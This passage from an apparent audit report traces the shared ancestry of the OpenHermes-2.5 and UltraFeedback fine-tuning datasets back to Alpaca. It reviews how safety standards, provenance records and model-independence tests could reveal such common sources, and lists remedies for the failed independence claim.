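The records refute the claim that the two fine-tuning datasets, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraFeedback, have no common root source and that no model shaped both. Both datasets descend from Alpaca, and through it from the 175 seed pairs of Self-Instruct. GPT-4 also wrote answers for one of OpenHermes-2.5's sources and graded answers in UltraFeedback. The records don't settle how much material each dataset inherited from Alpaca or how many questions appear in both, and each dataset has other sources that this audit did not trace to the end. The claim does not cover pretraining data, but a claim that did would also fail, because both base models learned from FineMath. An estimate of how often both models will miss a bad answer should therefore come from direct measurement, with TruthfulQA left out of the test, rather than from multiplying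 their failure rates.

The assessor would need to give a recall figure for a verdict of "supported", but doesn't need one for the refuted claim, because more searching couldn't reverse the refutation.

### What formal records would reveal

Several standards and one law call for records that might make such an audit easier. A useful test of these records is whether the one for OpenHermes-2.5, or for a model trained on it, would lead a reader to Alpaca, which is two steps back in OpenHermes-2.5's ancestry.

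| Record | What it covers | Would it reveal a grandparent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, dependent failure analysis | Causes that could make redundant parts fail together | Only if the analyst thinks to ask about training data |
| ISO/PAS 8800, data requirements | What a dataset must contain, and evidence that it does | Probably not, unless the safety analysis looks for it |
| W3C PROV | What something came from, and who made it | Yes, if each maker publishes a record and someone joins them up |
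| Croissant | Standard fields that describe a dataset | Only if someone records it |
| SPDX dataset profile | Licence, collection and processing | Only through linked records for the earlier datasets |
| EU public summary of training content | The main data collections behind a model | Usually not, because it describes the model's own training data |

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between redundant parts and develop each part to a less demanding level if the parts are sufficiently independent. A carmaker could therefore save money by claiming that two models learned from separate sources. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities. Errors inherited from a common dataset fit that definition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional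 safety* (2018) has a clause on analysing such failures and an annex on identifying them.

An analyst might not think of training data, however. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source software project, includes shared libraries, configuration data, staff and even social background. It doesn't include training data, although users are invited to add missing causes. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) adapts the analysis to machine learning, but its example is two models that depend on the same camera.

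Other guidance does mention data. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that redundant models can differ in both type and training dataset. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends a different model, different training data and a different development team for each component. But a team could follow all of this advice, training one model on GPT4-LLM and the other on Evol-Instruct, and both models would still learn from data derived from Alpaca.

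ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the car standards to AI and devotes a clause to data, including a safety analysis of each dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the required properties, "independence" and "traceability", that could help in judging a claim of separate sources. Independence means preventing information from leaking between datasets through their sources or collection methods. The paper's examples are mostly about one model's training and test data, such as neighbouring video frames that end up in both. The wording could also cover the training sets of two channels, but an assessor would have to choose to read it that way. Traceability, as the paper applies it, connects safety requirements to measurements and test results, and needn't extend to a dataset's ancestors.

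Fault tree analysis, one of the methods they recommend, could help. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes. If the event is "both models approve a dangerous answer", one branch should be "both learned the same error", and following that branch means asking where the two datasets came from.

PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, comes closest to a lineage graph. It can record that one item came from another, that a model influenced a dataset, or that a particular version belongs to a more general name. In W3C's example, Bob's record describes one report and Alice's describes a second report derived from it. The whole history appears only when the two records are merged. Merging would also work for dataset records if all the makers used the same identifiers.

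However, software can't assume that PROV's derivation links carry over from parent to grandparent. As W3C's *prov-o rec confusion* explains, the working group couldn't agree on whether C derives from A when C derives from B and B derives from A, so it left the rule out. Users who want the rule have to define their own relation. The exam archive that contributed nothing shows why this caution makes sense for datasets. PROV also allows a collection to have members that its record doesn't list, so a source's absence from the record isn't evidence that it wasn't used.

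Croissant is a common format for describing machine-learning datasets on sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer (2026), in *SetGo*, point out that it doesn't warn dataset makers about missing information. Their own tool does, but its checks are easy to pass. In a demonstration with climate data, the tool prompted the user for an identifier, a licence and a source. The user named a single source, the weather dataset ERA5, and the record's reusability score rose from 58 to 100 per cent. ERA5 itself combines many earlier observations, but the user didn't have to mention any of them. A record can therefore get a perfect score while naming only a dataset's immediate source.

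SPDX began as a way to list software components and their licences, and its newer dataset profile adds fields for how people collected and processed the data. SPDX can also record that one item descends from another, but many tools use it mainly for licence names, as *SetGo* does.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, covering the main data collections. If the summary listed OpenHermes-2.5, an assessor would at least know where to start tracing. But a summary of the main collections could leave out a small fine-tuning dataset.

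### Tests on the trained models

If the records are not enough, an assessor can examine the models themselves. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that compares two models' weights. It pairs up the most similar hidden units, the small components inside each layer, and checks whether their positions agree. Hidden units have no natural order, so if the two models started from different random weights, the closest match to unit 17 in one could be anywhere in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 17 in the copy will still resemble unit 17 in the original.

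Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One related model had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base model. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

A test result showing that two models' weights share an origin is strong evidence against a claim of separate sources that covers pretraining, because a fine-tuned model inherits whatever its base model learned. A negative result is almost no evidence about the models' data, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both learned from the same dataset or one learned from the other's answers.

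Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, don't need the second model's weights. Their test relies on the tendency of language models to remember recent training examples better than early ones. It calculates the rank correlation

$$\rho\big(\log \mu_B(x_i),\ t_i\big)$$

where $\mu_B(x_i)$ is the probability that model B gives to example $x_i$, and $t_i$ is the position of that example in model A's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model has no reason to favour the examples that A saw last. A model made from A does. For more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of seeing such a strong correlation by luck was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

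They also ran the test on two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on The Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy, so nearly everything in the second model's training data was also in the first's. The test showed almost no correlation and classified the models as independent. That result is correct for what the test measures, but anyone who cited it as evidence that the models learned from separate sources would be badly wrong.

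*Dataset membership* tests check whether a model learned from a particular dataset, which is closer to what an assessor needs to know. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a version by Maini and others that compares the model's performance on the dataset with its performance on similar examples the dataset's owner kept back. If the model does clearly better on the dataset, it probably learned from it. This can work even if the data passed through several other datasets first, as long as the text survived.

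The held-back examples have to stay private, because a developer who also trained on them would hide the difference between the model's results on those examples and on the published ones. Few public datasets have a private held-back set. Newly collected examples are a poor substitute, since they might be harder for reasons unrelated to whether the model was trained on them. The assessor also has to suspect a particular ancestor before testing for it, and the model may no longer show the effects of data from early in its training.

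Comparing the models' answers doesn't settle whether their sources were separate either. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. Close agreement therefore suggests some connection but doesn't show which kind. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that models used to filter, rewrite or grade the data leave little or no trace in the finished model's weights, so an assessor depends on disclosure to identify them.

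### Remedies for a failed claim

If the website team replaced one of its datasets, it would have to trace the replacement's ancestry before making the same claim again. For example, Dolly-15k, which employees of the company Databricks wrote by hand, looks like a good substitute for OpenHermes-2.5, but it is in the NEXUS graph for UltraFeedback. The connection may be remote, perhaps through a model that wrote some of the answers, but the team would still have to investigate it.

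Replacing only the model used to rewrite training data takes less work than also replacing the source pages. Ai2 did this for some of Olmo 3's training data, using Qwen instead of Llama. This can remove the first model's influence, but any source pages that stay the same still have the same gaps and errors.

The team could also keep OpenHermes-2.5 and delete the parts that cause the problem. NVIDIA did something similar for Nemotron-Cascade, a different model from Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA removed every fine-tuning example whose code repository also appeared in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, whether or not the text matched. Deleting by source catches rewritten examples that a text search would miss, but it requires a source tag on every record. For OpenHermes-2.5, it would mean removing at least the GPT4-LLM, Evol-Instruct and ShareGPT material, then tracing what remains.

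Collecting new data costs the most but gives the clearest result. Suppose the team gathers new questions from its own students and has teachers label them. The new dataset is a root source, so it has no ancestors. It is also newer than UltraFeedback, so it can't be an ancestor of UltraFeedback. The two datasets therefore can't have a common ancestor, and the assessor can conclude this without knowing the tracing recall. The assessor should still compare the datasets' contents, because students may copy questions from websites that also supplied UltraFeedback. The assessor should also check whether teachers pasted in answers from a chatbot, which would make the chatbot an ancestor.

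The last option is for the original team to make a weaker claim. It might be able to say that fewer than 1 per cent of the questions in either fine-tuning dataset have a near-duplicate in the other, if a comparison of the files confirms this. The team should give the matching method and threshold, and state in the same sentence that both datasets descend from Alpaca.
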